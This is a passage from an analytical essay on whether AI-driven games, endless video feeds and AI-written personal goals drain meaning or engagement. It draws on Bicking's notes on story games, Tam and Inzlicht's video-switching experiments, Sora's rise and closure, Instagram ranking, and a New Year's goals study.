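In DayZ the error could be more serious. If a company tested a softer version in which dead characters kept their equipment, the player who used to stop for two weeks after each death would come back the next day, and the company's figures would probably improve. A system trained on those figures would adopt the change, even though 77% of the surveyed players liked the rule it removed. That would be a clear case of the second step in the critics' argument, a limit that adds meaning but lowers measured engagement. The figures might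 later fall if players stopped caring whether they survived. The company would discover this only if it ran the test long enough and asked people why they had left.

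## Story games written by language models

DayZ can make death permanent because the game records which characters are dead. A story game that runs on a language model, software that continues a piece of text, may keep no such record.

The best-known of these games is AI Dungeon, which appeared in December 2019. Each turn has three steps:

1. The model writes a passage, such as a knight's arrival at a ruined castle.
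2. The player types what her character does next.
3. The program sends her action and the story so far to the model, which writes the next passage.

On each turn, the model has only the text the program sends it. According to Shailleen's *AI Dungeon Alternative* (2026), AI Dungeon sends the recent story, a summary, standing instructions, and any notes on characters and places that match the current scene. All of this has to fit within 2,000 tokens for free players and 32,000 on the most expensive plan. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so if each turn takes 100 words, the free limit covers at most 15 turns and the largest about 240. After that, the program trims the oldest text or drops some of the notes, so an innkeeper who hated the player may greet her as a friend. Shailleen is promoting a rival game, but these limits come from AI Dungeon's own help pages.

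### The treasure chest

More memory doesn't help with facts that nobody has written yet. The programmer Ian Bicking (2025) gives the example of a player who finds a suspicious treasure chest and can open it or inspect it for traps. The model hasn't yet written whether the chest is trapped or what it holds. It may write a trap if she inspects the chest, but a heap of gold and no trap if she opens it. Her choice therefore affects what the chest was like before she touched it, as well as what happens next.

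Bicking calls such a story ungrounded. Grounding means that some facts are fixed before the player finds them. In a grounded game, the chance that this chest has a trap is the same whatever she does next. In an ungrounded game, the chance can depend on her action, because the model writes a continuation that fits, and stories seldom mention an inspection that finds nothing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model writes a trap 70% of the time when she inspects the chest and 20% when she opens it. A careful player would then meet more traps than a reckless one. Scratches around the lock couldn't warn her of a needle either, since no needle would exist until the model wrote one.

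Older text adventures don't have this problem. According to Dias (2026) in *Poirot Fanfiction, Post-Post-Vampires, AI Slop Bans*, Inform, a programming language that hobbyists created to write them, comes with working systems for carrying objects and moving between places. The game keeps track of whether a key is in the player's bag or somewhere else. Even in No Man's Sky, where nobody designed the planets one by one, the rules determine where a lake is before anyone lands.

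Bicking thinks players won't immediately notice the lack of grounding but will feel it, and that it undermines their autonomy. It probably harms their sense of competence at least as much, because nobody can get better at judging chests that have no contents. People who run tabletop role-playing games also make things up as they go, and their players enjoy it, but a good host remembers what she has invented, and the other people at the table will complain if she contradicts it.

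### Bicking's game of Hidden Door

Hidden Door is a story game set in the worlds of existing books. Bicking played it on its first public release in August 2025, choosing *The Wizard of Oz* and a character named Moussa, who teaches etiquette.

Almost everything Moussa tried succeeded. Bicking, hoping to fail, typed that Moussa was teaching etiquette to some wildflowers, and the lesson worked. When Moussa reached a toll bridge, the game gave him a pouch of coins in the same sentence that introduced the bridge. He killed a giant slug with a salt shaker that Bicking had just made up. By then Bicking's goal was to fail at something, and he finally did when he had Moussa try to seduce a monster, part tiger and part bear, with good manners. The monster injured Moussa and his companion, the Scarecrow, which Bicking thought was appropriate. Bicking then chose an option in which Moussa whispered that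 he had a plan, though neither Bicking nor the game had said what it was. Bicking typed that Moussa was carrying out the plan, and Moussa and the Scarecrow won. The Scarecrow bandaged Moussa, and the injury no longer mattered.

The objectives were just as easy. "Deal with Boq", about a wealthy Munchkin, was already complete when it appeared, though Bicking had done nothing about it. He compares this to a child who claims to be thinking of a number and tells you that every guess is right.

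Eventually Bicking got bored and typed that Moussa was jamming a compass down Boq's throat. "Boredom breeds cruelty, the simple desire for something to matter," he writes. The game allowed it, and Boq died. The Scarecrow backed away and asked what Moussa had done, one of the few times any character had objected to anything. When Bicking went back to being nice, everyone forgave him at once, which disappointed him. In contrast, the DayZ player who shot a teammate by accident was still making amends a year later.

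Hidden Door's characters forgave easily, much like those in the imaginary story app, who forgive the reader so that she will keep reading. But nothing in Bicking's account suggests that the company trained them to hold his attention, so easy forgiveness alone does not show that a company has optimized a story for engagement.

This is one person's experience of a first release, and Bicking was deliberately testing the game's limits, so it's hard to say how often an ordinary player would fail. Someone who wanted a gentle trip through Oz might have enjoyed the same story. PowerWash Simulator does well with almost no way to fail, though its players can at least see that what they clean stays clean.

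### Settling the facts first

Bicking's main remedy is to make the model write down the details of the story before it writes the prose: where the character is, who else is there, how they feel about one another and what the player hasn't discovered yet. When it offers a choice, it would also write the result of that choice, using a dice roll to decide whether the action succeeds. A failed action should disrupt the story without necessarily ending it.

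For example, before the player sees a treasure chest, the model could write a note that the lock has a poisoned needle in it and the chest holds 40 silver coins. The program would store the note, hide it from the player and send it back to the model every turn. The player would find the needle if she inspected the chest, but would get hurt if she opened it without checking.

In an earlier project, a text adventure called Intra, Bicking gave part of this job to ordinary code, which tracks the player's location and which doors are locked. The program also turns whatever the player types into an attempt, so "Marta and Ama get into a disagreement" becomes an attempt by the player to provoke one. The model then has to describe what success and failure would look like and rate the difficulty before it decides the outcome.

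The model may still ignore the dice if a different result seems to fit the plot better, so a lenient model could let everyone win. Intra is also unfinished, and few of its actions change the stored facts. Bicking doesn't report testing either set of ideas with players. Still, the ideas suggest that a designer could add lasting consequences to these games without making anything scarce or killing anyone's character.

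### Why no AI game had become a major hit

In March 2026 the game designer Frank Lantz asked in *Why No AI Games?* why language models had not produced a significant new kind of game, and he gave three explanations. He wrote that AI Dungeon was most popular in 2021 and has gradually declined since, because most of its appeal was the novelty of generated text. He also mentioned Suck Up!, in which vampires try to talk their way into people's houses, and Death by AI, a party game in which an AI judges whether each player survives.

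**Business models.** A developer usually pays another company every time a player takes a turn, and Lantz says these costs nearly bankrupted Death by AI when it launched. Bicking quotes one 2025 price of $0.30 per million tokens read, at which a turn costs about one cent if the model reads 32,000 tokens. A player who takes 100 turns every evening would cost the developer almost $29 a month, not counting the text the model writes. The supplier can also change the model without warning, and such changes ruined some of Lantz's prototypes.

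**Player hostility.** Lantz thinks that players have decided almost unanimously that they don't want generative AI in their games.

**The nature of fun.** Lantz gives this explanation the most weight. He had expected the dreamlike logic of language models to be more fun than the rigid logic of older games, and years of experiments changed his mind. He now thinks fun comes from simple, predictable things, such as a ball or a stick, that combine in surprising ways. A language model is complex and surprising from the start, so the player has no simple rules to learn and build on.

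*It's 2026...where are all the AI NPCs?* (2026), by Frisson Labs, a company that has spent almost two years on AI characters for games, says its readers can't name a game they play because of such characters. The first explanation it gives for this is cost.

Several of Lantz's readers replied by pointing to Infinite Craft, a browser game in which the player combines two things, such as fire and water, and a language model names the result. Lantz tried it and says it didn't change his view much. The game may even support his view, because it stores each result as soon as someone has seen it. From then on, the same pair always makes the same thing, which gives players fixed recipes they can learn and share.

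Another reader thought Lantz had overlooked chat itself, which the reader saw as a new kind of play because people ask chatbots silly questions, run role-playing games with them and act out romances. None of this shows up in a games store. The reader gave no figures, but it's a reasonable objection to counting only products that look like traditional games. The reader didn't address whether this kind of play has the lasting results that Bicking found missing.

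Spectre Collie's *The Only Way To Win*, a blog post openly hostile to generative AI, argues that better models might not help. It argues that every game needs a reliable record of its current state, and that models lose the oddness that made their mistakes funny as they become more useful. The argument about oddness rests mainly on one humor blog, but the point about records matches Bicking's experience.

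The game Status suits the technology better. The player joins an imitation of Twitter full of characters from a favorite film or series and tries to climb socially. Buckenham, in *An actually interesting and actually existing game that uses LLM technology*, argues that it works because people already expect much of what they read on Twitter to be nonsense. Whatever meaning the posts have comes from the statistics the game keeps on the player's progress and relationships. Buckenham enjoyed the fantasy but doubted that people would still be playing in a few years.

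### What Steam reviewers thought

Bazzaz and Cooper's *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (August 2026), the first large comparison of players' reactions, used 508,192 English-language reviews from Steam. About a third were of 5,970 games whose developers had disclosed using generative AI, and the rest were of 5,186 games that players had tagged as procedurally generated.

Reviewers recommended the AI games 68.4% of the time and the procedural games 86.3% of the time. The AI games were more often free or unfinished, and their reviewers had played them for less time. After Bazzaz and Cooper accounted for these differences, the odds of a positive review were still 37% lower for AI games. The gap in recommendation rates was 8 percentage points among paid games and 33 among free ones, but it disappeared among games in Steam's "free-to-play" genre, so the role of price is unclear.

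To find out why, three people sorted 600 reviews that mentioned AI into themes. The complaints included:

- **Poor quality**, such as hands with extra fingers, robotic voices and translations that nobody had checked. Many reviewers took these as signs that the developer didn't care.
- **Objections in principle**, mostly about artists losing work. Some reviewers enjoyed a game and gave it a thumbs down anyway.
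- **Dishonesty**, where a developer had hidden or played down its use of AI.

A few reviewers complained that a developer hadn't used AI, usually because they wanted it to fix a bad translation. Others praised games in which AI was part of the play, for example through open conversation with characters or a story that responded to the player. One enjoyed a game in which an arrogant AI king mocks players whose stories bore him. Unlike Hidden Door's characters, the king can withhold approval.

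Bazzaz and Cooper chose the 600 reviews so that 70% were negative, so the sample can't show how common each opinion is. Only 4.7% of all reviews of AI games mentioned AI. More than two-thirds of the reviews were positive, so "almost unanimously" seems too strong a description of players' hostility, although people who refuse to buy AI games rarely review them.

The study is also weak evidence about grounding. Developers mostly use AI to make pictures, voices and translations before a game goes on sale, and flaws in these, such as a badly drawn hand, are unrelated to whether a treasure chest in the game has contents. The reviews do suggest that many players care who made something and how much effort it took, as Felix Nolan did in the video that Willison quoted. In an earlier experiment by Bazzaz and Cooper, players could barely tell AI-made levels from human-made ones, but they rated a level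 as less fun if they believed AI had made it. They may also have guessed "AI" because they weren't enjoying the level.

The hostility continued through late 2026. In October, the puzzle game Stackflow received negative reviews after its developer was late to disclose its use of AI (Holmes, 2026, *Tetris-inspired roguelite Stackflow hit EA last year*). In November, the studio House House apologized for using chatbots' suggestions to solve technical problems (Kerr, 2026, *Big Walk developer House House apologises for generative AI usage*), although no player would have seen those suggestions.

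### Generated worlds and generated code

World models are the visual counterpart of text story games. They generate each frame of a scene from the earlier frames and the player's controls. Oasis, a 2024 imitation of Minecraft, had a visual version of the treasure chest problem. Willison's *Genie 2* describes how, if a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost her location and generated a new world.

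Google DeepMind's Genie models have improved on this. Genie 3 could retain a user's change for up to a minute. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google announced Genie 4 for selected testers in late October 2026. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to subscribers of Google's AI Ultra plan on November 18. Users can change the weather or add a character while they explore, and the worlds have realistic movement and sound. But according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page, continuous interaction is limited to around a minute, and objects can drift or change. A player's changes, such as knocking down a wall, would not still be there the next day.

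Newer language models can also make a game by writing its code. Willison (2026) calls October 2026 an inflection point for building games by describing them to an AI. On December 3 Google released Pillowfort, a tool that uses its Gemini 4 models to turn an idea or a sketch into a playable game. Takahashi (2026), in *Google Labs shows off Pillowfort experimental AI game*, reports that developers had told Google that text-only game generators "can feel like a slot machine", because asking for a small change could break something that already worked.

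In a game of this kind, the AI can write the program before anyone plays. The program can store the chest's contents as any other game does, and the player can learn its rules. If Lantz's theory is right, such games will be more fun than stories a model improvises. It's too early to tell whether they are, since the tools are only weeks old and their makers haven't published evidence on how much players like the games.

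### Weak models, design or engagement

These games have several faults, and they probably don't share a cause. The table gives the likeliest one for each.

| Fault | Likeliest cause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moussa is in a car, then on foot, then in the car again | Weak model | Bicking suspected an older model and knew of better ones at similar prices |
| The chest has no contents until the player acts | Design | Even an excellent model writes only the next passage unless the program asks for hidden facts and stores them |
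| Objectives appear as they are completed | Design | The program could set an objective first and check it later |
| Early events drop out of the story | Design and cost | Longer memory costs more every turn, though a program can store key facts cheaply |
| Actions succeed and characters forgive | Unclear | The prompts may not ask for failure, or the model's training may have made it too agreeable |
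| A generated world lasts about a minute | Limits of current models | Google DeepMind lists it among the model's limitations |

Engagement pressure could explain the success and forgiveness if the company chose a model or prompts that kept people playing, but nothing in Bicking's account shows that it did. The evidence from other games is thin. Buckenham observes that players of Status really advance by continuing to use it. In an October 2026 playtest of Dominus Automa, a game in which a hero fights monsters while the player is away, the hero could contact players through the messaging app Telegram. Tipa (2026) shows one message in which the hero reports how many monsters it has killed and asks the player to "please come back to the game soon". Phone games have sent reminders for years, but this one comes from a character the developers invite players to build a relationship with. It is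 unknown whether the message brought anyone back.

AI Dungeon's memory limits create a different kind of commercial pressure. A player who is tired of repeating details about her innkeeper can pay for a longer memory, so the company may gain from her frustration. But a longer memory costs the company more to provide, unlike a rare virtual sword.

Those costs also give companies a reason not to maximize playing time. When players pay a flat monthly fee, the most profitable ones keep subscribing but seldom play. A commenter on Spectre Collie's post looked into many games that use generative AI and found that most allowed no more than about 15 minutes of free play a day, compared with about an hour in typical free phone games. Companies may stop limiting play if models become cheaper to run or if they start showing advertisements between chapters.

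A company could test how much engagement pressure matters by running two versions of the same game, one with a model trained to increase playing time and one with a model that wasn't. It could then count how often, in each version, a character the player has betrayed is still angry ten turns later.

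## Endless video: the switching experiments and the Sora app

Someone bored with a video on YouTube or TikTok can swipe to another without having to type, as she would in an AI story game, and the videos never run out. In *Fast-Forward to Boredom*, the psychologists Tam and Inzlicht (2024) use the term "digital switching" for skipping between or within videos or other online content. They ran seven experiments with 1,223 people to find out why people do it and whether it relieves boredom.

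### What people expect from switching

Boredom seems to make people switch videos. In Study 1, Tam and Inzlicht gave 140 American adults ten minutes with dull videos and ten minutes with interesting ones. The typical person skipped to the next video eight times in the dull set and four times in the interesting one.

People also expect switching to reduce boredom. In Study 2, 231 students at the University of Toronto imagined watching videos with and without the option to skip. On a scale from 1 to 7, their predicted boredom averaged 3.56 if they could skip and 4.59 if they couldn't, and 81% said they would prefer to be able to skip.

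### What switching did

In Study 3, another 159 students from the same university did what the earlier group had only imagined. They watched videos for two ten-minute periods, in an order that varied among students. In one period, they watched a single ten-minute video and couldn't skip any of it. In the other, they had seven five-minute videos and could move on to the next one whenever they liked. The videos were documentaries on subjects such as animals, history and how products are made, and were rated about equally interesting in pilot tests.

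The students were more bored when they could switch (an average rating of 3.72, compared with 3.26 when they couldn't). They also found watching less meaningful (3.87, compared with 4.47), paid less attention and were less satisfied.

These effects are small (*d* = 0.25 for boredom and 0.33 for meaning). Each student took part in both conditions, so *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. If the changes follow a bell curve, about 60% of students were more bored when they could switch, and about 63% found watching less meaningful. Switching therefore did not harm a large minority of students, and may have helped some of them.

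Study 4 gave similar results for skipping within a video. The students spent ten minutes on a 50-minute documentary, either watching straight through from the beginning or skipping around. The table shows the average ratings from the five experiments that compared watching or reading with and without switching.

| Study | Participants and material | Boredom without switching | Boredom with switching | Meaning without switching | Meaning with switching |
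|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 159 students, assigned videos | 3.26 | 3.72 | 4.47 | 3.87 |
| 4 | 166 students, one long video | 3.02 | 3.47 | 4.74 | 4.27 |
| 5 | 174 students, YouTube | 2.49 | 2.74 | 4.01 | 3.86* |
| 6 | 178 adults, online articles | 2.57 | 2.58* | 4.82 | 4.68* |
| 7 | 175 adults, assigned videos | 2.38 | 2.40* | 4.78 | 4.58* |

\* The difference was not statistically significant.

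Some of the effect in Study 3 may have come from the videos themselves, since a ten-minute documentary has more time to develop its subject than a five-minute one. Study 4 avoided that problem but used only one video per condition, so a quirk of either video could have affected the result.

It's also unclear whether switching made the students more bored or just failed to relieve their boredom. In both studies, they weren't significantly more or less bored after switching than when they arrived. It's safer to conclude that switching didn't give them the relief that the students in Study 2 had predicted.

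### When people choose their own videos

In Study 5, which was closer to ordinary life, students spent ten minutes on YouTube as they usually would and another ten minutes watching one video of their choice without skipping. They were slightly more bored when they could switch, but that difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for their boredom at the start and between the two periods. Satisfaction, attention and meaning were about the same either way.

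One reason may be that the students switched very little. The typical student clicked on only two videos when free to watch as usual. Tam and Inzlicht also excluded 31 students who admitted ignoring the instructions, some of whom may have had the strongest urge to skip.

Students in this study were more satisfied with YouTube videos they had chosen (about 5.2) than students in Study 3 were with an assigned documentary watched straight through (4.3). But they found their own choices less meaningful, if anything (4.0 compared with 4.5). The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different people, but it is a small example of how satisfaction and meaning can diverge. A system trained on satisfaction would favor the students' own choices.

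### Older adults and the order of events

Studies 6 and 7 were less conclusive. On average, switching made no significant difference to boredom or meaning in either study. Tam and Inzlicht recruited American adults from a wider range of ages and backgrounds, with average ages of about 41 and 36. Participants in Study 6 read online articles, and those in Study 7 watched videos.

Boredom depended on order, which the averages don't show. In Study 6, people were more bored by whatever came second. Those who started with a single article were less bored by it (2.13) than by the articles they could switch between afterwards (2.54). Those who started by switching were less bored while switching (2.63) than during the single article that followed (3.07). The same thing happened in Study 7.

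One explanation is that people were getting tired of the experiment. To allow for this, Tam and Inzlicht looked only at the first thing each person did, an analysis they hadn't planned. In Study 6, people who started with one article were less bored than people who started by switching, and found the reading more meaningful (5.29 compared with 4.63). In Study 7, neither difference was significant. Tam and Inzlicht calculate that they would have needed 872 participants to detect the small difference in boredom reliably, about five times as many as they had.

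Average ratings of meaning were lower with switching in all five experiments, although only two of the differences were significant. The effect is probably real but small, at least for students watching videos someone else picked. But each rating comes from one question asked after a few minutes of viewing or reading, so the experiments can't show how years of switching affect a person's sense of meaning.

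The experiments better support the third step of the critics' case, that users don't choose to restore limits themselves. Most students wanted an option that made the experience slightly worse for students like them, much as most of Gilbert and Ebert's students wanted to be able to exchange their posters.

### Attention and opportunity cost

Tam and Inzlicht think boredom comes from a gap between how absorbed a person is and how absorbed she wants to be. She switches videos to close the gap. But switching interrupts her attention, so she becomes less absorbed and soon wants to switch again. She also misses the parts that would have made the video coherent, which could explain why it seems less meaningful. The lower attention ratings in Studies 3 and 4 fit this account.

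A second possible cause is opportunity cost, what a person gives up by doing one thing instead of another. A viewer halfway through a video about octopuses may enjoy it less if she knows she could be watching one about volcanoes. In Study 7, Tam and Inzlicht asked people whether they felt they were missing out on other videos. The average was 3.71 when they could switch and 3.18 when they couldn't.

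However, those people weren't significantly more bored when they could switch, so a feeling of missing out isn't enough to make people bored. Tam and Inzlicht suggest that it may cause boredom only when people can't act on it. That would explain why people who had just browsed several videos were more bored when they had to stay with one. If this is right, someone who has used an endless feed for years may dislike a finite one that she would once have enjoyed.

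In most of these experiments, switching couldn't lead to anything much better because Tam and Inzlicht had deliberately chosen similarly interesting material. Switching might be more worthwhile in an app that can find or generate exactly what a viewer wants, but she might also have less reason to leave a video she liked.

The imaginary story app does the switching for its reader, before she can decide whether a slow part is worth getting through. She might be less bored than someone who keeps skipping, because she never has to search, but she would also never reach the scene the slow part sets up.

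### Breaks and large choices

Even if switching spoils a video, an interruption can make it more enjoyable. In *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions*, Nelson, Meyvis and Galak (2009) found that people enjoyed television programs more when advertisements interrupted them, although they said they would rather watch without advertisements.

Nelson and colleagues attribute the effect to adaptation. A viewer enjoys a program less as she gets used to it, and a break partly restores her enjoyment. The quality of the advertisements made no difference. The effect disappeared for programs that viewers don't get used to, as the explanation predicts.

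These results can be consistent with Tam and Inzlicht's. A viewer returns to the same program after an advertisement but usually starts something unrelated after a swipe. A feed with no breaks might therefore have both disadvantages, because she adapts to the stream as a whole without becoming absorbed in any part of it. None of these experiments tested that combination, and the advertising studies measured enjoyment, not meaning.

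Another common argument is that having too many options makes people unhappy or unable to choose. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), who set up a jam-tasting stall in a grocery store. About 30% of the shoppers who stopped at a display of six jams later bought some, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24.

Later studies often failed to find this effect, which psychologists call choice overload. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Choices?* and found an average effect of almost zero (*d* = 0.02). Results varied widely, with larger selections helping in some experiments and doing harm in others. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman concluded that large selections are more likely to cause trouble when the options are hard to compare or when people don't know what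 they want.

A large supply of videos is therefore not necessarily a problem. Choice overload may not apply to most feeds, because the viewer sees one video at a time instead of comparing many, and she only has to decide whether to keep watching. But she can easily reverse that decision, and in D'Angelo's dating experiment, the least satisfied people were those who chose from many profiles and could still change their minds.

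### Sora's launch and its feed

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched an app called Sora on September 30, 2025. A user described a scene, and an AI model turned the description into a short video with sound. Other people could watch the video in a feed much like TikTok's and make their own versions of it. A feature called Cameo let users put themselves and consenting friends into new videos.

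Users requested every video on Sora, and the feed then picked from what they had made. The case is therefore better evidence about AI-made material than about the system that critics fear, which would create material for one viewer to hold her attention.

OpenAI also published rules for the feed that read like a response to the critics. *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) describes ranking videos to favor "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling". Users could describe in plain language what they were in the mood for. The feed prioritized videos from people they were connected to over videos from strangers, and parents could control continuous scrolling for their teenagers.

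It's hard to know how closely the feed followed these aims, because OpenAI lists the signals it uses but not their weights. The list includes views, likes, comments and follower counts, which most engagement-optimized feeds also use. It also includes remixes, which fit the stated aims better because a remix is something the user makes. The description would match a feed that mostly rewarded views as well as one that mostly rewarded remixes.

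### Downloads and time spent

Sora was an immediate hit. It reached a million downloads in five days, faster than ChatGPT had, although it was available only on iPhones and only by invitation. Broderick and Bumas, in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*, give monthly figures from the analytics company Appfigures:

| Downloads | Launch to end of October 2025 | November | December |
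|---|---|---|---|
| Sora on iPhone | 2.7 million | 1.9 million | 1.5 million |
| Sora on Android | not yet available | 1.4 million | 1.7 million |
| Sora in total | 2.7 million | 3.3 million | 3.2 million |

People downloaded TikTok more than 18 million times in December. Comparing downloads should favor a new app, because fewer people already have it.

Accounts of Sora's decline differ on December. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) reports that new downloads fell 32% from November to December, but the totals above, also from Appfigures, fell by only about 3%. The decline is clearer by February 2026, when monthly downloads were about 1.1 million, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk.

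Download counts don't measure how many people keep using an app. The blog post *OpenAI's Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store* collects usage estimates from two other analytics companies. Similarweb estimated that Sora had a million daily users in November and 750,000 in December. Sensor Tower estimated in early December that users spent an average of 13 minutes a day on Sora, compared with 90 on TikTok.

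Time spent on Sora is a poor guide to how much good the app did, as playing time is for video games. An average of 13 minutes would be a failure for a company trying to maximize engagement, but OpenAI said it wanted people to create rather than scroll passively. Someone who spent 13 minutes making a birthday video for her brother, sent it to him and closed the app would have used Sora much as OpenAI intended. She would count the same in the average as someone who got bored after 13 minutes of strangers' videos.

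Interest in watching Sora videos on other platforms also faded. Users could easily post their videos to TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, and several accounts collected the best ones. According to Broderick and Bumas, those accounts' most successful posts all came within a week or two of the launch. In the first half of December, only 20 YouTube videos tagged as Sora's reached a million views, and one popular Instagram account had stopped posting.

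### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would close Sora, and the app went offline on April 26. The reasons people lost interest in the app may differ from OpenAI's reasons for closing it, since companies don't always base such decisions on popularity.

Cost is a strong explanation for the closure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says that users peaked at about a million and then fell to about 500,000. At a million dollars a day, that works out to $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month. ChatGPT Plus, which included a limited number of Sora videos, cost $20 a month, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

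OpenAI was worried about Sora's cost before users left. Roko's Basilisk quotes Bill Peebles, the head of the Sora team, calling the economics "completely unsustainable" in October 2025, within weeks of the launch. Cost therefore helps explain why the app closed but not why users left, unless limits on how many videos they could make put them off.

OpenAI was also changing direction. It told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics. The Decoder reports that competition from Anthropic, another AI company, led OpenAI to move its limited computing power to coding, business products and AI agents. It also canceled plans to train new video models. On this account, Sora might have closed even if its users had stayed, because OpenAI expected to earn more by using its chips for other work.

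The videos themselves gave OpenAI more reasons to close the app. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted videos of public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers after complaints from families and an actors' union. There were also copyright problems, and some OpenAI staff worried that low-quality videos made to attract attention would damage the company's reputation. The restrictions may also have driven some users away, since the early lack of them had helped the app go viral. But they arrived as initial curiosity was fading, so we can't separate the two effects using the figures.

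Weak social ties are a more interesting explanation because they involve accountability. In October 2025, the technology analyst Ben Thompson praised Sora for giving everyone with an iPhone a creative outlet. He later changed his mind, saying that AI content would never be human, "which is what humans want most of all".

Real people used Sora and could praise or object to one another's videos, but most of a new user's friends were probably on other apps. If she made a video of her brother winning an Olympic medal, she'd get more reactions by posting it on Instagram, where he and his friends would see it. Sora made it easy to post videos on other apps, so she had little reason to return to Sora's feed. Any new social app faces the problem that its users' friends are elsewhere, even if people make all of its content by hand.

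| Explanation | Could it explain why people left? | Could it explain why OpenAI closed the app? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost | Only through limits on use | Yes, and OpenAI raised the problem early |
| Change of strategy | No | Yes, by OpenAI's own account |
| Moderation and copyright | Possibly, if restrictions made the app less fun | Partly |
| Weak social ties | Yes | Indirectly, through low use |
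| Fading novelty | Yes, and the early peak in reposts supports it | Indirectly, through low use |
| Lack of meaning | Possibly, but nobody measured it directly | Indirectly, through low use |

The data can't show whether people left because the videos lacked meaning, since none of it comes from asking them why they stopped. Downloads and daily users would fall in much the same way whether people found the videos empty, ran out of jokes to make or missed their friends.

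They also don't show that people left AI video in general. Broderick and Bumas found that four of the top ten YouTube channels in summer 2025 consisted entirely of AI-generated videos. People watched those videos on a platform that also had plenty of human-made ones. Sora's decline might mean that people don't want a feed of only AI videos, or just that they didn't want Sora's.

### Vibes

Meta launched Vibes, its own feed of AI-made video, a few days before Sora came out. Dorn (2025) reviewed Vibes for the New Statesman in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, and asked whether TikTok's model could work "when nearly everyone involved is a bot".

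Meta thought it could. According to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as 'Superintelligence' Drive Accelerates*, the company's managers said in October 2025 that retention looked good, that use was growing every week, and that people were making more than ten times as many images and videos in the app as before Vibes. But they gave no retention figure, and Vibes was only about a month old. Sora also looked like a success at that age. And the number of images and videos people make doesn't measure how much anyone wants to view them.

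By early 2026, Vibes ranked above Sora among free photo and video apps in the US App Store, according to *OpenAI's Sora now sits at #71 in the US App Store*. This is mild evidence that AI video wasn't bound to fail, though the ranking doesn't show whether Vibes had many loyal users or was just doing less badly than Sora.

### AI ranking on Instagram

Instagram is a useful contrast because its AI mostly selects videos and photos that people have posted rather than making them. In the second quarter of 2026, time spent on Instagram grew by more than 10% from a year earlier. In its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Meta attributed most of this growth to better recommendations. A year before, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had credited AI recommendations with a 6% increase, according to Axios's *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025). The two figures may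 not measure exactly the same thing.

Language models label features of every public Instagram post, such as its topic and tone, which gives the ranking system more information. They also help engineers test changes to the ranking. One update to Reels, Instagram's short videos, drew on more of each user's history and increased sessions by 0.15%. Instagram has 2 billion daily users, so even if each opened the app only once a day, the update would add three million sessions a day.

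Meta describes increases in time spent and in sharing as strong indicators that it is matching people with better content. Better matching could explain the extra time, but the switching experiments suggest that boredom could too. Someone who switches videos because she is bored might keep scrolling if switching keeps her bored. Tam and Inzlicht fixed the viewing time at about ten minutes, so their experiments don't show whether she would stay longer. Sharing is somewhat better evidence of a good match, because it usually means that someone thought a video was worth another person's time.

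The Instagram figures don't show that people prefer human videos to AI ones either. Instagram had its users' friends, years of data about their tastes and a habit of daily use before any of these improvements. Sora launched with none of these except some users' ChatGPT histories. A fair comparison would put human and AI videos in the same feed, rank them the same way, and ask viewers afterwards what they thought of each.

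Meta does give users some control. On a page called "Your Algo", they can describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of on Instagram. Meta reports retention of over 80% among people who use a similar tool on Facebook. This suggests they find it useful, but people who bother to adjust a feed probably differ from those who don't. Asking for more gardening videos also doesn't set a limit on how many to watch.

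Courts have exerted stronger pressure. When Meta announced the increase in time spent, it was facing lawsuits accusing it of deliberately making its apps addictive to young people (TechSpot, *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram*). In August 2026, it reached an $18 billion settlement with 48 US states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health. Meta agreed to take steps to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in age-appropriate accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The settlement doesn't prove that the apps caused harm, and those terms largely don't cover adults' feeds.

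Meta now plans to add generated material to these feeds. On the July call, Zuckerberg said the company's new image and video models would supply a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" alongside posts from friends and from creators users don't follow. Those videos would reach people who already open Instagram every day, and advertising could pay for the computing. Sora had neither advantage, so its failure is weak evidence about whether people will watch generated videos on Instagram.

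## Goals and work produced by AI

To make a video with Sora, the user only had to describe the scene. People also use AI for more personal work, such as reviewing a colleague's performance or setting goals for the coming year. If effort is part of what makes such work matter, people may lose something when AI does it for them, even if the result is better.

Several recent experiments have tested this with AI systems that were not optimized for engagement. The experiments therefore show what happens when AI removes effort, but not what happens when a company profits from holding people's attention.

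### Three goals for the new year

Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized but Unowned*, recruited 470 American adults who had not yet made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including what had felt rewarding or frustrating. Chi and colleagues then randomly split them into two groups.

One group read a short explanation of SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound) and wrote three of their own. The other group received three SMART goals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had written from their reflections, and had to retype them word for word so that both groups typed a similar amount.

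Suppose a woman wrote that she loved walking with her sister but had rarely found the time. On her own, she might write that she wants to see her sister more and get outside. The AI might write her a goal of walking with her sister for 45 minutes every Saturday until the end of March. (These invented goals are shorter than those in the experiment.) The AI's goal is better by the SMART criteria, as the AI's goals usually were in the experiment. Another AI model scored the AI's goals at 4.69 out of 5 on average and people's own at 3.70 (*d* = 2.26). Human raters who checked 90 of the goals also preferred the AI's.

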